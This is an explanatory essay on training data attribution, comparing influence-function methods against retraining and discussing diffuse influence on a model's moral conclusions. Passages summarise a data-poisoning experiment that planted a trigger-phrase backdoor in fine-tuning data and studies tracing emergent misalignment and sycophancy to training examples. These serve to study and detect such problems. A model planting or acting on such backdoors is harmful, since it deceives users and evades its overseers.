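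To show that mismatch alone can change a ranking, they needed a model simple enough for near-exact calculation. They used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with a penalty on large parameters that gives the training objective a single best solution. In each run they trained on 20,000 images and ranked 1,000 candidate images by influence on each of 1,000 queries. They then varied one choice at a time and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

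They used four measures of behaviour and compared the query loss with each of the other three. The model gives every class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The query loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class. The hard margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The soft margin is a strictly monotonic function of the query loss.

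| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Candidates with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query loss and soft margin | 1.00 | 100% |
| Behaviour | Query loss and hard margin | 0.75 | 82% |
| Behaviour | Query loss and correct class's logit | 0.41 | 57% |
| Intervention | Removal and a very small extra weight | 0.98 | 78% |
| Intervention | Removal and a large extra weight | 0.77 | 75% |
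| Training process | One further step and five further steps | 0.96 | 99% |
| Training process | One further step and re-optimisation, represented by the influence-function formula | 0.04 | 52% |

For 43 per cent of candidates, the image helped the prediction by one measure, loss or logit, and harmed it by the other, though neither calculation is wrong. An image can raise the logits of all the classes by the same amount, which raises the correct class's logit but leaves its probability unchanged. The τ of 0.04 in the last row means the two rankings are almost unrelated. Li and colleagues found similar effects of behaviour and training process in a small neural network, where removing examples and giving them extra weight also produced nearly unrelated rankings.

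The perfect agreement in the first row can be proved. If one measure of behaviour is a strictly increasing function of another, whichever counterfactual model has the higher value on one also has the higher value on the other, so both measures rank the training examples identically. A sentence's probability and its log-probability therefore give the same ranking. The margin would too if "binds" and "does not bind" were the only possible replies, but a language model can give many others, so in practice the margin is a different query.

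Li and colleagues also tested whether a query about an answer finds the same sources as a query about the reasons for it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,000 school science questions with explanations. They gave 500 examples a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question, then tried to recover each group by attribution. A ranking scored 1 if it put all the corrupted examples first and about 0.1 if its order was random. For wrong answers, queries based on the answer token scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while queries based on the explanation loss scored between 0.11 and 0.13, hardly better than chance. The advantage reversed for swapped explanations, where a simple gradient-similarity method scored 0.60 with the explanation loss and 0.24 with the answer margin.

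In the promise example, a query about the verdict could give low scores to the documents on reliance even if the model took its argument from them. To find out where the reasons came from, an investigator needs a separate query about them.

Li and colleagues' last experiment shows how a badly chosen query can hide the source of a behaviour. They planted 500 examples that taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context, and the trick worked on 81 per cent of test questions. They then used TracIn to rank the training data, removed the top 500 examples and retrained. With the answer's logit as the query, the removed set contained 84 per cent of the planted examples, and the trick's success rate fell to 5 per cent. With the explanation loss as the query, the removed set contained only 11 per cent of them, and the success rate stayed at about 80 per cent.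 Someone who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that no small group of training examples was responsible. The attribution method mattered too, since TRAK and simple gradient similarity left the success rate near 80 per cent with all four queries tried.

### Tracing a trait instead of a sentence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) develop the activation-based query in *Concept Influence*. They observe that someone who asks why a model flatters its users wants to understand a tendency that could appear in many different replies, but ordinary influence functions tend to return documents that superficially resemble one particular reply. Their method replaces f(θ) in the influence formula with v · a(x, θ), where v is a direction that represents the trait, and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. Scoring 1,000 examples took about as long with this method (1,170 seconds) as with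 an ordinary influence function (1,161 seconds).

Kowal and colleagues tested trait-based queries on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in arithmetic. They then ranked the examples by their influence on a trait, either "evil" or sycophancy, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, and retrained. Another language model rated how strongly the retrained models showed the trait. They report that trait-based queries separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones better than ordinary influence functions did, for all four datasets and both traits.

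In one example, the fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on using a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The ordinary influence function gave most credit to clusters of training text about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. With the "evil" direction as the query, the credit went to clusters about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The two calculations differed only in the query, yet their scores correlated at just 0.37 to 0.45 on every dataset except the medical one, which fell outside that range.

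Attribution to a trait still requires a direction that captures the trait. The study tested broad traits, "evil" and sycophancy, but not a specific proposition such as the claim about promises to animals. It also offers only indirect evidence about averaging over paraphrases. The results hardly changed when the queries used five of the model's worst replies instead of one, but those replies shared a trait and did not reword the same claim.

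Kowal and colleagues also derived versions that need less compute because they drop the gradients. The one that needs the least scores a document by how far its own activations point along v, and is about 20 times as fast. It gave the best results on a real collection of training conversations, where it kept 5 per cent of the data without loss of conversational ability. But on the arithmetic dataset it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong answer about hair clips does not look evil, even if training on many such answers makes a model behave worse. For the same reason, this method could miss the advice columnist, whose replies contain nothing about promises or animals.

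Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from several families, which score documents by gradients, by the model's own activations, by embeddings from separate models (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), or by shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and used each method to score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset. Methods from different families agreed little, and the correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods came from the same family. Even these results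 may overstate the agreement, because the test fits a new weight for each query and allows it to be negative, so a reversed ranking also counts as predictable.

Low agreement doesn't show which family is right, and the families may not measure the same thing. Li and colleagues prove that a similarity score equals the exact influence of an artificial intervention that ignores the training example's label. Someone producing a certificate could try several methods and queries and report whichever result clears the document, a kind of misuse Schoenegger and Roth warn about. An investigator could guard against this by fixing the query, the intervention and the training process before seeing any scores.

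### Wikipedia edits about animal welfare

The closest study with moral content is *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026). It examines 125 edits, on 115 pages, from a real campaign by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. These volunteers add sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles about restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. The researchers disclose affiliations with animal-welfare research organisations.

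The first experiment applied TrackStar, which compares the directions of gradients, to Llama 3.1 8B. It used 72 sections of Wikipedia articles, pairing each of 36 on animal welfare with one on another subject from the same page, such as a company's history. It ran 80 queries about animal welfare and 90 about unrelated facts concerning the same companies and people. For the animal-welfare queries, 68 per cent of the five highest-scoring sections were on animal welfare. For the unrelated queries, 52 per cent were, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Because both sections in a pair concern the same company, this is a fairly careful test of whether the scores follow the topic.

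The second experiment used MAGIC, which differentiates through the training run. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 118 edited sections and 118 random passages from elsewhere in Wikipedia. They did this with five random seeds, which changed the order of the documents. With every seed, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare queries were all edited sections. For the unrelated queries, four to six of the top ten were edited sections. The order within the top ten varied with the seed. One section, on a restaurant group's pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens, reached the top ten in four of the five runs.

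They also fine-tuned one model on the edited sections alone and another on the random passages, and compared their perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is lower when a model predicts text better. On the animal-welfare text, the first model scored 8.4 and the second 12.4, which is the 32 per cent improvement that the paper reports. The original model scored 11.9, so the improvement over it was 29 per cent. The abstract describes the animal-welfare text as held out from training, but the methods section describes testing each model on the same two sets of text used for training. If the methods section is correct, part of the gain may come from the first model having memorised those sections.

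These results are good evidence that the scores can detect a topic. They are much weaker evidence of where a moral judgement came from, because the queries contain no moral judgement. The paper's examples are questions and search phrases such as "Supermarket E cage free eggs", and a model could become better at predicting such phrases without forming any view about cages. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how well the model predicts text, not what a chatbot says in conversation. They also note that they had no animal-welfare text by other writers for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of the volunteers' framing from the effect of the subject.

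The scale is also very different from pretraining. The edits made up half of the 236 documents in the MAGIC experiment, and the alternatives were random passages on other subjects, so it is unsurprising that the edits came first. The paper argues that the effect would shrink only two- to fivefold in the largest commercial models, partly because developers give Wikipedia extra weight. But that estimate compares the sizes of pretraining corpora, while the experiment measured the effect of fine-tuning on a tiny dataset. If the sections average 300 tokens and extra weight and repetition multiply their presence by nine, as the paper assumes, they would make up about one part in 50 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

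### Which wording shifts a model's stance on animals

A companion study gives further reason to doubt that perplexity measures moral learning. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) examined which features of writing about animals change a model's stance. Before settling on a measure, they tried perplexity, and moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects. When they rewrote the passages so that both versions contained nearly the same animal-welfare words, the differences almost vanished. They concluded that the model had learned vocabulary rather than a stance.

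They replaced perplexity with a margin. Each of their 50 test items has a prompt and two possible continuations, one that favours the animals and one that mentions the same concern but reaches a different conclusion, for instance by accepting a trade-off. The margin is the average log-probability per token of the pro-animal continuation minus that of the alternative. Because the two continuations share most of their animal-welfare vocabulary, the effect of general familiarity with the subject should largely cancel out.

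The training data consisted of 1,000 pairs of short passages, each pair describing the same situation but differing in one of ten features, such as whether the claim is hedged. For each feature, Brazilek and Dunn fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 without it, using five random seeds, and compared the margins. Assertions of certainty raised the margin by 0.192 per token relative to tentative claims. Over ten tokens, that multiplies the ratio of the pro-animal answer's probability to the alternative's by about seven. Moral vocabulary, emotion words, evaluative claims, narrative structure, severe harm and immediacy also raised the margin. Hedging lowered it by 0.142 and concrete sensory description by 0.064, while first-person writing made no detectable difference. In a second model, Mistral 7B, nine of the ten effects had the same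 direction and six were statistically significant.

The original Llama model already preferred the pro-animal continuation on 48 of the 50 items, and most of the fine-tuning runs weakened that preference. For most of the helpful features, then, "raised" means that passages with the feature weakened the preference less than passages without it. The pro-animal continuations also tend to be more declarative and the alternatives more concessive, as Brazilek and Dunn point out. A model trained on hedged passages might therefore favour the alternatives because of their style, which could explain part of the effects of certainty and hedging.

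The two animal-welfare studies also suggest that different queries favour different documents. In the Wikipedia study, where the query was a prediction loss, sections with specific, dated commitments ranked near the top, and brief statements of a politician's position were among the least influential. In the wording study, where the measure was a margin between stances, text that asserted a position had the stronger effect. The comparison is loose, since a dated pledge about eggs differs from a sensory description of a trapped animal. Still, someone who relied on the prediction loss could dismiss documents that a test of the model's stance would identify as influential.

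Brazilek and Dunn had also tried to score their passages individually with MAGIC. The effects shrank towards zero as the dataset grew from 100 pairs to 1,000, and the largest ones changed sign between versions. They attribute this to the paired passages being so similar that their gradients are almost identical, which leaves a difference that is mostly noise from the order of training. Yet fine-tuning on 100 such passages at a time shifted the Llama model's margin for nine of the ten features. The MAGIC runs used ordinary animal-welfare queries rather than the margin, so it is unclear whether the individual scores failed because each passage had too little effect or because the query measured the wrong thing.

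## How closely do the scores match actual retraining?

Even with a well-chosen query, an attribution score is only a prediction of the result of retraining. Quirke and colleagues tested four methods against retraining on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then retrained it 400 times on reduced data and compared each method's predictions with the actual results for 50 test passages.

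| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Pearson correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 96% |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 0.43 | 19% |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 0.30 | 9% |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4% |

The Pearson correlation measures how close the predictions and the results lie to a straight line. Its square, in the last column, is roughly the share of the variation in the results that the predictions account for. MAGIC's predictions are close to perfect, but it needs several training runs per query, so it can't be used for large-scale pretraining. The two methods that researchers have applied to pretraining data, EK-FAC and TrackStar, are the least accurate of the four.

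### Why influence functions disagree with retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining to five sources. They started from actual retraining and changed one feature of the procedure at a time until they reached the influence formula.

The warm-start gap arises because a neural network has many equally good settings of its parameters, and where training ends depends on where it starts. Leave-one-out retraining starts again from the initial parameters. The influence formula describes small changes to the finished model's parameters, so it is closer to continuing to train that model without the document.

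Damping causes the proximity gap by keeping the result closer to the original model. Damping of strength λ is equivalent to a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² for moving the parameters θ away from their trained values θˢ.

The non-convergence gap appears when developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, as they usually do. If someone then trains the model further without one document, the parameters move partly because the document is missing and partly because training continued. Bae and colleagues consider the effect of longer training a nuisance, and I think they are right, because it isn't evidence about the document.

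The other two sources are errors in the ordinary sense. Linearisation error comes from extrapolating a curved response along a straight line, and solver error comes from approximating the product with the inverse Hessian.

### What influence functions estimate instead

Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions give fairly accurate estimates of something other than retraining, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the parameters would change if the document's weight changed while the model kept its other predictions, and its own parameters, close to what they were. In symbols, it is the θ that minimises

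(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θˢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here yᵢ(θ) is the network's raw output on document i, and setting ε = −1/N removes document z. The last term is the damping penalty. The first term replaces the training loss with a penalty for changing the model's outputs, the Bregman divergence:

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yˢ) · (y − yˢ).

This is how far the loss at the new output y lies above its tangent at the old output yˢ. It is zero if the output has not changed. For a language model, minimising it amounts to training on the original model's predicted probabilities instead of the tokens that actually came next.

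*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that neither penalty is ever negative and both are zero at θˢ. The trained model therefore minimizes the new objective when ε is zero, even if it did not minimize the training loss, so the influence function can be derived. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for this function, not an approximation to the influence for retraining.

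To see how large the differences can be, suppose a model should learn the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4, but its developers stop training at θ = 5. The table gives the change in θ from 5 when an investigator removes the 10, with λ set to 0.1.

| Procedure | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Train to the minimum without the 10 | −2.50 |
| Do the same with the damping penalty | −2.22 |
| Replace the training loss with the Bregman divergence, which gives the proximal Bregman response function | −1.11 |
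| Extrapolate linearly, which gives the damped influence function | −0.91 |

There is no warm-start gap because this model has only one minimum, and no solver error because the arithmetic is exact. The largest difference, between the second and third rows, is the non-convergence gap. Even with all five numbers included, further training would have lowered θ by 1.

Bae and colleagues measured all five sources on small networks, each time deleting one of 20 randomly chosen training examples. In logistic regression, where the loss has a single minimum, every source was small. In the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps outweighed the two errors on every task. For a two-layer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest. For five networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they also calculated rank correlations between the influence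 estimates and three possible targets:

| Network | Retraining from the initial parameters | Continuing from the trained model | Proximal Bregman response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions per network, each figure could easily be off by 0.2, but the difference between the first and last columns is too large to be explained by that error. LeNet's Pearson correlation with the proximal Bregman response function was 0.93, but its rank correlation was only 0.52. This can happen when the scores match a few large effects well but get the order of the many small ones mostly wrong, which is a reason for caution about low scores.

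Bae and colleagues point out that most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not require exact agreement with retraining. A certificate does, because it is about what a model trained without the document would have concluded. Suppose an essay on promises, read early in training, led the model to think of promises in terms of reliance, and thousands of later documents built on that idea. The proximal Bregman response function penalises changes to the model's current predictions on those later documents, so the essay could have almost no effect by this measure even if a model that had never read it would have reached a different conclusion.

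These experiments also don't show that solver error is always small. Bae and colleagues used an iterative solver on small networks, while studies of large language models use cruder approximations to the curvature and often compress the gradients. In Quirke and colleagues' test, TrackStar compressed each module's gradient to 1,024 numbers, while EK-FAC used no compression. They describe TrackStar's lower score as consistent with its compression. But the two methods also estimate curvature differently, and TrackStar rescales its gradients, so the test doesn't show how much the compression reduces accuracy.

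### The strongest reply to the sceptics

By 2024, there was good reason to doubt that influence functions were useful for language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly in most of its tests. It attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and a weak link between changes in a model's parameters and changes in its behaviour.

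MAGIC addresses much of this criticism. It differentiates through the actual training run, so it needs neither an inverse Hessian nor a converged model. Its only substantial remaining error comes from linearisation. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 per cent of the training data, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Existing methods scored about 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC's predictions also had the right scale, so they could be compared directly with the measured loss. The effects of training data on a neural network are therefore predictable, at least in these settings, and other methods score low mostly because of their approximations.

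The experiments were limited, though. The GPT-2 experiment used 4,608 passages of 512 tokens each, about 2.4 million tokens in total. The Gemma experiment used about 300,000 examples of instructions and replies, and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen model. Both experiments started with a pretrained model, so their results don't cover what either model learned in pretraining. They also relied on the fixed randomness and smooth training that MAGIC requires.

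The third criticism, about behaviour, is still persuasive. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores identify examples whose removal changes what a model does. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5 per cent of training examples with the highest scores for abstention and the 2.5 per cent with the lowest. They then deleted these examples or doubled their weight, and retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

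The effects were weak and inconsistent, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and no better than those of changing random examples. Trying other weights didn't help. But when Luo and colleagues kept the instructions in the selected examples and rewrote the replies, the models changed substantially. They abstained more often when the new replies declined to answer, and less often when the new replies gave an answer. Rewriting random examples had a much smaller effect, so the scores had identified something real about the selected examples.

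Rewriting examples is a poor test of where a behaviour came from, because it adds a lesson that was not in the original data. A rewritten example can teach a model to abstain even if the model learned nothing about abstention from the original version. The failure of deletion is more relevant to a certificate, but that failure may have occurred because EK-FAC ranked the examples badly, because other examples taught the same behaviour, or because the query was a poor match for the behaviour. The query was the average log-probability of sample replies, while the test counted how often the model declined.

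Removing high-scoring training data has the expected effect in some cases. Quirke and colleagues describe an experiment on emergent misalignment in which removing the examples identified by attribution reduced the bad behaviour at least as much as removing those flagged by a leading classifier of harmful text. They also used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology relevant to biosecurity. Removing the highest-scoring 10 per cent of tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 per cent. This is good evidence that the high-scoring text was influential, but it doesn't test whether the low scores were accurate.

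### Scoring one document in a long training run

The linear datamodeling score tests predictions for groups of documents, but a certificate may depend on the score of a single document. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions for single examples. They removed an example from one training step, replayed all the later steps, and measured the change in the final loss. They then compared this change with the estimates from methods that follow a model through training.

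A major source of error was that the formulas assumed plain gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the current gradient. Most developers instead use AdamW, which uses running averages of past gradients to set a separate step size for each parameter. When Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW, the rank correlation for GPT-2 rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67.

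Most of the remaining error came from linearisation, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining. Each step adds a small error, and later steps carry it forward. The lowest correlation for Llama came at the highest learning rate tested, 0.000006, far below the rates developers normally use in pretraining. If the pattern holds at that scale, the least reliable scores will be those for documents used early in pretraining, and a low score for such a document would be especially weak evidence.

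These results don't contradict MAGIC's near-perfect scores. Ilyas and Engstrom evaluated predictions for groups of examples under smooth training, while Deng and colleagues ranked examples one by one. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, and their largest model had about a billion parameters.

### The same data can produce a different model

Training starts from random parameter values, and a toy model shows how this can hide a document's effect. Suppose the model has two parameters, a and b, and training fits only their sum to the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Gradient descent moves both parameters by the same amount, so if they start at a = 0 and b = 0, they end at a = 2 and b = 2. If they start at a = 3 and b = 0, they end at a = 3.5 and b = 0.5.

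If the query is a, changing the starting point changes the result by 1.5, while removing the 10 lowers a by only 0.75 from either starting point. Someone who compared a run with the 10 to a run without it could therefore easily get the direction of the effect wrong if the runs had different starting points. A single comparison gives the right answer when the starting point is fixed.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) build this randomness into the definition of influence. They treat a training run as a random draw from the models that a dataset could produce, and define a document's influence as the change in the distribution of the model's results on a query when the document is removed. They argue that low correlations with leave-one-out retraining do not prove that influence functions have failed, because removing one document may shift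 the distribution by far less than the results vary between runs.

The number of runs needed to measure such an effect grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. Suppose the log-probability of "Yes, the promise binds" has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. An investigator then needs about 44 runs with the essay and 44 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of −0.3 at the 5 per cent significance level. For an effect of −0.003, they need about 440,000 of each. Finding no effect in a handful of retrained models therefore rules out only large effects.

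Because training is random, the average effect of removing a document is also an incomplete measure. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training example whose removal shifted the average prediction the most, and another whose removal shifted it only modestly but greatly increased the spread between runs. A document could affect a moral conclusion in the same way. Suppose that with a certain essay in the training data, every run gives the conclusion a log-probability of −2, and that without it half the runs give −1 and half give −3. The average effect is zero, even though removing the essay changes the log-probability in every run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the linear datamodeling score measures only how well a method predicts average effects.

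They also give a mathematical reason to trust influence functions more than the original derivation justifies. Unrolled differentiation tracks a document's effect on the parameters through each training step. Near a minimum, that effect settles at the document's gradient divided by the curvature, which is the influence function's estimate. They prove this more generally for losses with many minima, provided the learning rate shrinks suitably and training settles in one of them. Large language models may not meet these conditions. The result also leaves out changes in flat directions, and their experiments used only small networks trained on concrete-strength data and handwritten digits.

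If the certificate is about one existing model, the comparison should keep that model's random choices fixed. If it is meant to show that training on this data would lead to the conclusion even without the essay, the comparison should average over many runs. MAGIC's high scores are for one fixed run. EK-FAC might score higher than 0.26 at predicting averages, because a test on one fixed run also includes effects specific to that run.

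### Why a high correlation leaves low scores uncertain

A high linear datamodeling score can hide a large error in one document's score, as the earlier example of a missed document showed. Chen and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the linear datamodeling score for a query is approximately the correlation between the estimated influences of all the documents and their true influences. This makes it possible to work out how large a single mistake could be. Suppose a method is exactly right about N documents with a typical influence of σ, and gives a score of zero to one more document whose true influence is a. If the influences average out to about zero, the correlation r satisfies

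r² = Nσ² / (Nσ² + a²), and so a = σ √N √(1/r² − 1).

With 4,608 documents and a correlation of 0.98, a document with about 14 times the typical influence could get a score of zero without pulling the correlation below 0.98. With 300,000 documents, it could have about 110 times the typical influence, and with the 365 million passages of the English C4 collection, almost 3,900 times. The same correlation is therefore weaker evidence about any one document as the corpus grows.

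Researchers also average the score over queries, so a method that is perfect for 49 queries and useless for the fiftieth still averages 0.98. The test queries in these studies were mostly ordinary prediction losses, so a method with a high average could still fail on the one moral question an investigator cares about.

Low scores would still be uncertain if every influence were exact. Let f(w) be the query when the document has weight w in training, so that w = 1 includes it and w = 0 removes it. Taylor's theorem gives

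f(0) = f(1) − f′(1) + ½ f″(w̃)

for some w̃ between 0 and 1. An exact score of zero means only that f′(1) = 0. To limit the effect of removing the document, an investigator would also need to limit the second derivative f″ over the whole range from 0 to 1, and none of the attribution methods described here does that. Deng and colleagues come closest with a formula that estimates each example's linearisation error without retraining. On small image classifiers, its rank correlation with the measured error was between 0.83 and 0.89. It can suggest which scores deserve the least trust, but it puts no upper limit on the error.

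### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

These experiments are far from feasible on the largest deployed models. Quirke and colleagues ran simple gradient similarity on a 72-billion-parameter model and EK-FAC on a 14-billion-parameter model, each on one machine with eight graphics processors. The calculations fit on such a machine, but scoring an entire pretraining corpus takes much more computation. The largest full pass described so far used TrackStar and covered 160 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token corpus. TrackStar also had the lowest score of the four methods on GPT-2.

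Checking the scores would be even harder, because a test like Quirke and colleagues', with 400 retrained models, would require pretraining a frontier model 400 times. Researchers can test smaller models and hope that the accuracy carries over, but Deng and colleagues found that errors build up over training, which is a reason to doubt it.

Outsiders cannot compute attribution scores for most commercial models because they don't have the training documents, which even companies that publish a model's parameters often keep private. Only the developer could produce a certificate for such a model, and outsiders would have to trust both the developer's list of training documents and its scores.

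## What happens when influence is spread over many documents?

A model's conclusion can depend entirely on its training data even if every document has a leave-one-out effect close to zero. This can happen through redundancy, where many documents teach the same thing and removing any one of them changes little, or through accumulation, where each document adds a little and only the total has a noticeable effect. Both are forms of diffuse influence, meaning influence spread over so many documents that each one's share is small.

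### Redundancy

Suppose fifty essays in the training set argue that promises bind because others rely on them, and training on any one of them is enough for a model to conclude that a promise to an animal binds. The log-probability of "Yes, the promise binds" is −1 if training included at least one of the essays and −6 if it included none. Removing any single essay leaves the log-probability at −1, so all fifty leave-one-out effects are zero. Removing all fifty lowers it by 5, which makes the answer about 150 times less probable.

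The Shapley value divides this total effect among the essays. Let v(S) be the query after training on a set of documents S. In a training set of N documents, the Shapley value of document i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The factorials make this equivalent to adding the documents one at a time in random order, noting how much the query changes when i arrives, and averaging over all orders. An essay changes the query only if it arrives before the other 49, which has a probability of 1/50. Each essay therefore gets 1/50 of the total effect, or 0.1.

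The Shapley value gives the essays credit that the leave-one-out effect does not, but each essay's credit shrinks as the redundancy grows. If there were 50,000 such essays, each would get only 0.0001.

This case is also hard for datamodels. A regression on random subsets can detect one essay's influence only from subsets that lack the other 49. A random half of the data lacks all 49 about once in 560 trillion draws. A random tenth lacks them in about 0.6 per cent of draws, so training thousands of models on random tenths could reveal the effect. An investigator who instead removed documents at random would have to remove about 98.6 per cent of the corpus to have an even chance of removing all fifty essays. A model trained on the remainder might fail to reach the conclusion because it had learned so little.

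### Accumulation

Suppose that a million documents each raise the log-probability of the answer by 0.00001 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and that these effects add up. Together they contribute 10 nats, which makes the answer about 22,000 times more probable. Suppose also that the error in each attribution score and the variation between training runs both have a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. Each document's effect is a thousandth of that standard deviation. An investigator would need about 16 million training runs with a document and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting its effect at the 5 per cent significance level.

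The Shapley value doesn't help here. Each document adds the same amount regardless of which others are present, so its Shapley value is also 0.00001.

Adding up the scores doesn't help much either. If the errors in a million scores are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10 nats, which is as large as the total effect. Retraining once without all million documents would show a drop of 10 nats against noise of 0.01, but this requires knowing which documents to remove.

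A verdict can also depend on influence spread over many documents. Suppose the log-odds margin between "binds" and "does not bind" is −5 without a million documents and +5 with them. Together, the documents change the odds from about 150 to 1 against the conclusion to 150 to 1 in favour. If their effects are equal and additive, removing any one of them leaves the margin at 4.99999 and the verdict unchanged. So if a document contributes only when removing it changes the meaning of the answer, none of the million contributed, even though together they reversed the verdict.

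### Why small effects are normal

Learning theory gives a reason to expect small individual effects in a model that has learned a general pattern. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define an algorithm trained on m examples as having uniform stability β if, for every training set S, every example i in it and every test example z,

|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_S∖i, z)| ≤ β.

Here A_S is the model trained on S, A_S∖i is the model trained on S without i, and ℓ is the loss. So β is an upper limit on how much removing any single example can change the loss on any input. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable if β shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

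They prove that stable algorithms generalise, meaning that they do about as well on new examples as on their training examples. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss on new examples ≤ average training loss + 2β + (4mβ + M) √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With m = 1,000,000 examples, M = 1, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.000001, the expected loss on new examples exceeds the training loss by at most about 0.006. If β were 0.001, the limit would be about 4.9, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) points out that this bound stops being meaningful once β reaches about 1/√m.

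Intuitively, a model's answer to a new question shouldn't depend on which examples it happened to see. If many different samples of human writing would have taught a model that promises bind because others rely on them, no single document in its own sample matters much. Each document's effect can therefore be small even if the model's conclusion depends entirely on the data.

Stability limits the influence of a group of examples much less tightly than the influence of a single example. If removing one example changes the loss by at most β, removing k examples one after another can change it by up to about kβ. Suppose β = 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With a million examples, removing one changes the loss by at most 0.000001, but removing a tenth of them could change it by about 0.1. That 0.1 limit doesn't shrink as the training set grows, provided the same fraction is removed.

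The theorem does not cover language models as developers train them. It assumes that training involves no randomness and that the order of the examples doesn't affect the result. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove stability for methods that penalise complexity, such as support vector machines, and they note that simply minimising the training error is not stable in their sense. A language model that can recite a passage it saw only once also can't have a tiny β, because removing the passage would sharply raise the loss on it. So the theory makes small effects unsurprising but doesn't guarantee them. Differential privacy is a formal guarantee that deliberately limits each document's influence.

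### Measurements on models of up to 52 billion parameters

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues measured how influence is distributed across training sequences in models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. On their scale, a score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence in training would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1 nat. For the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a sequence that scored above 1. A typical answer contains far more than 1 nat of information, so they concluded that the model had learned these answers from many sequences collectively.

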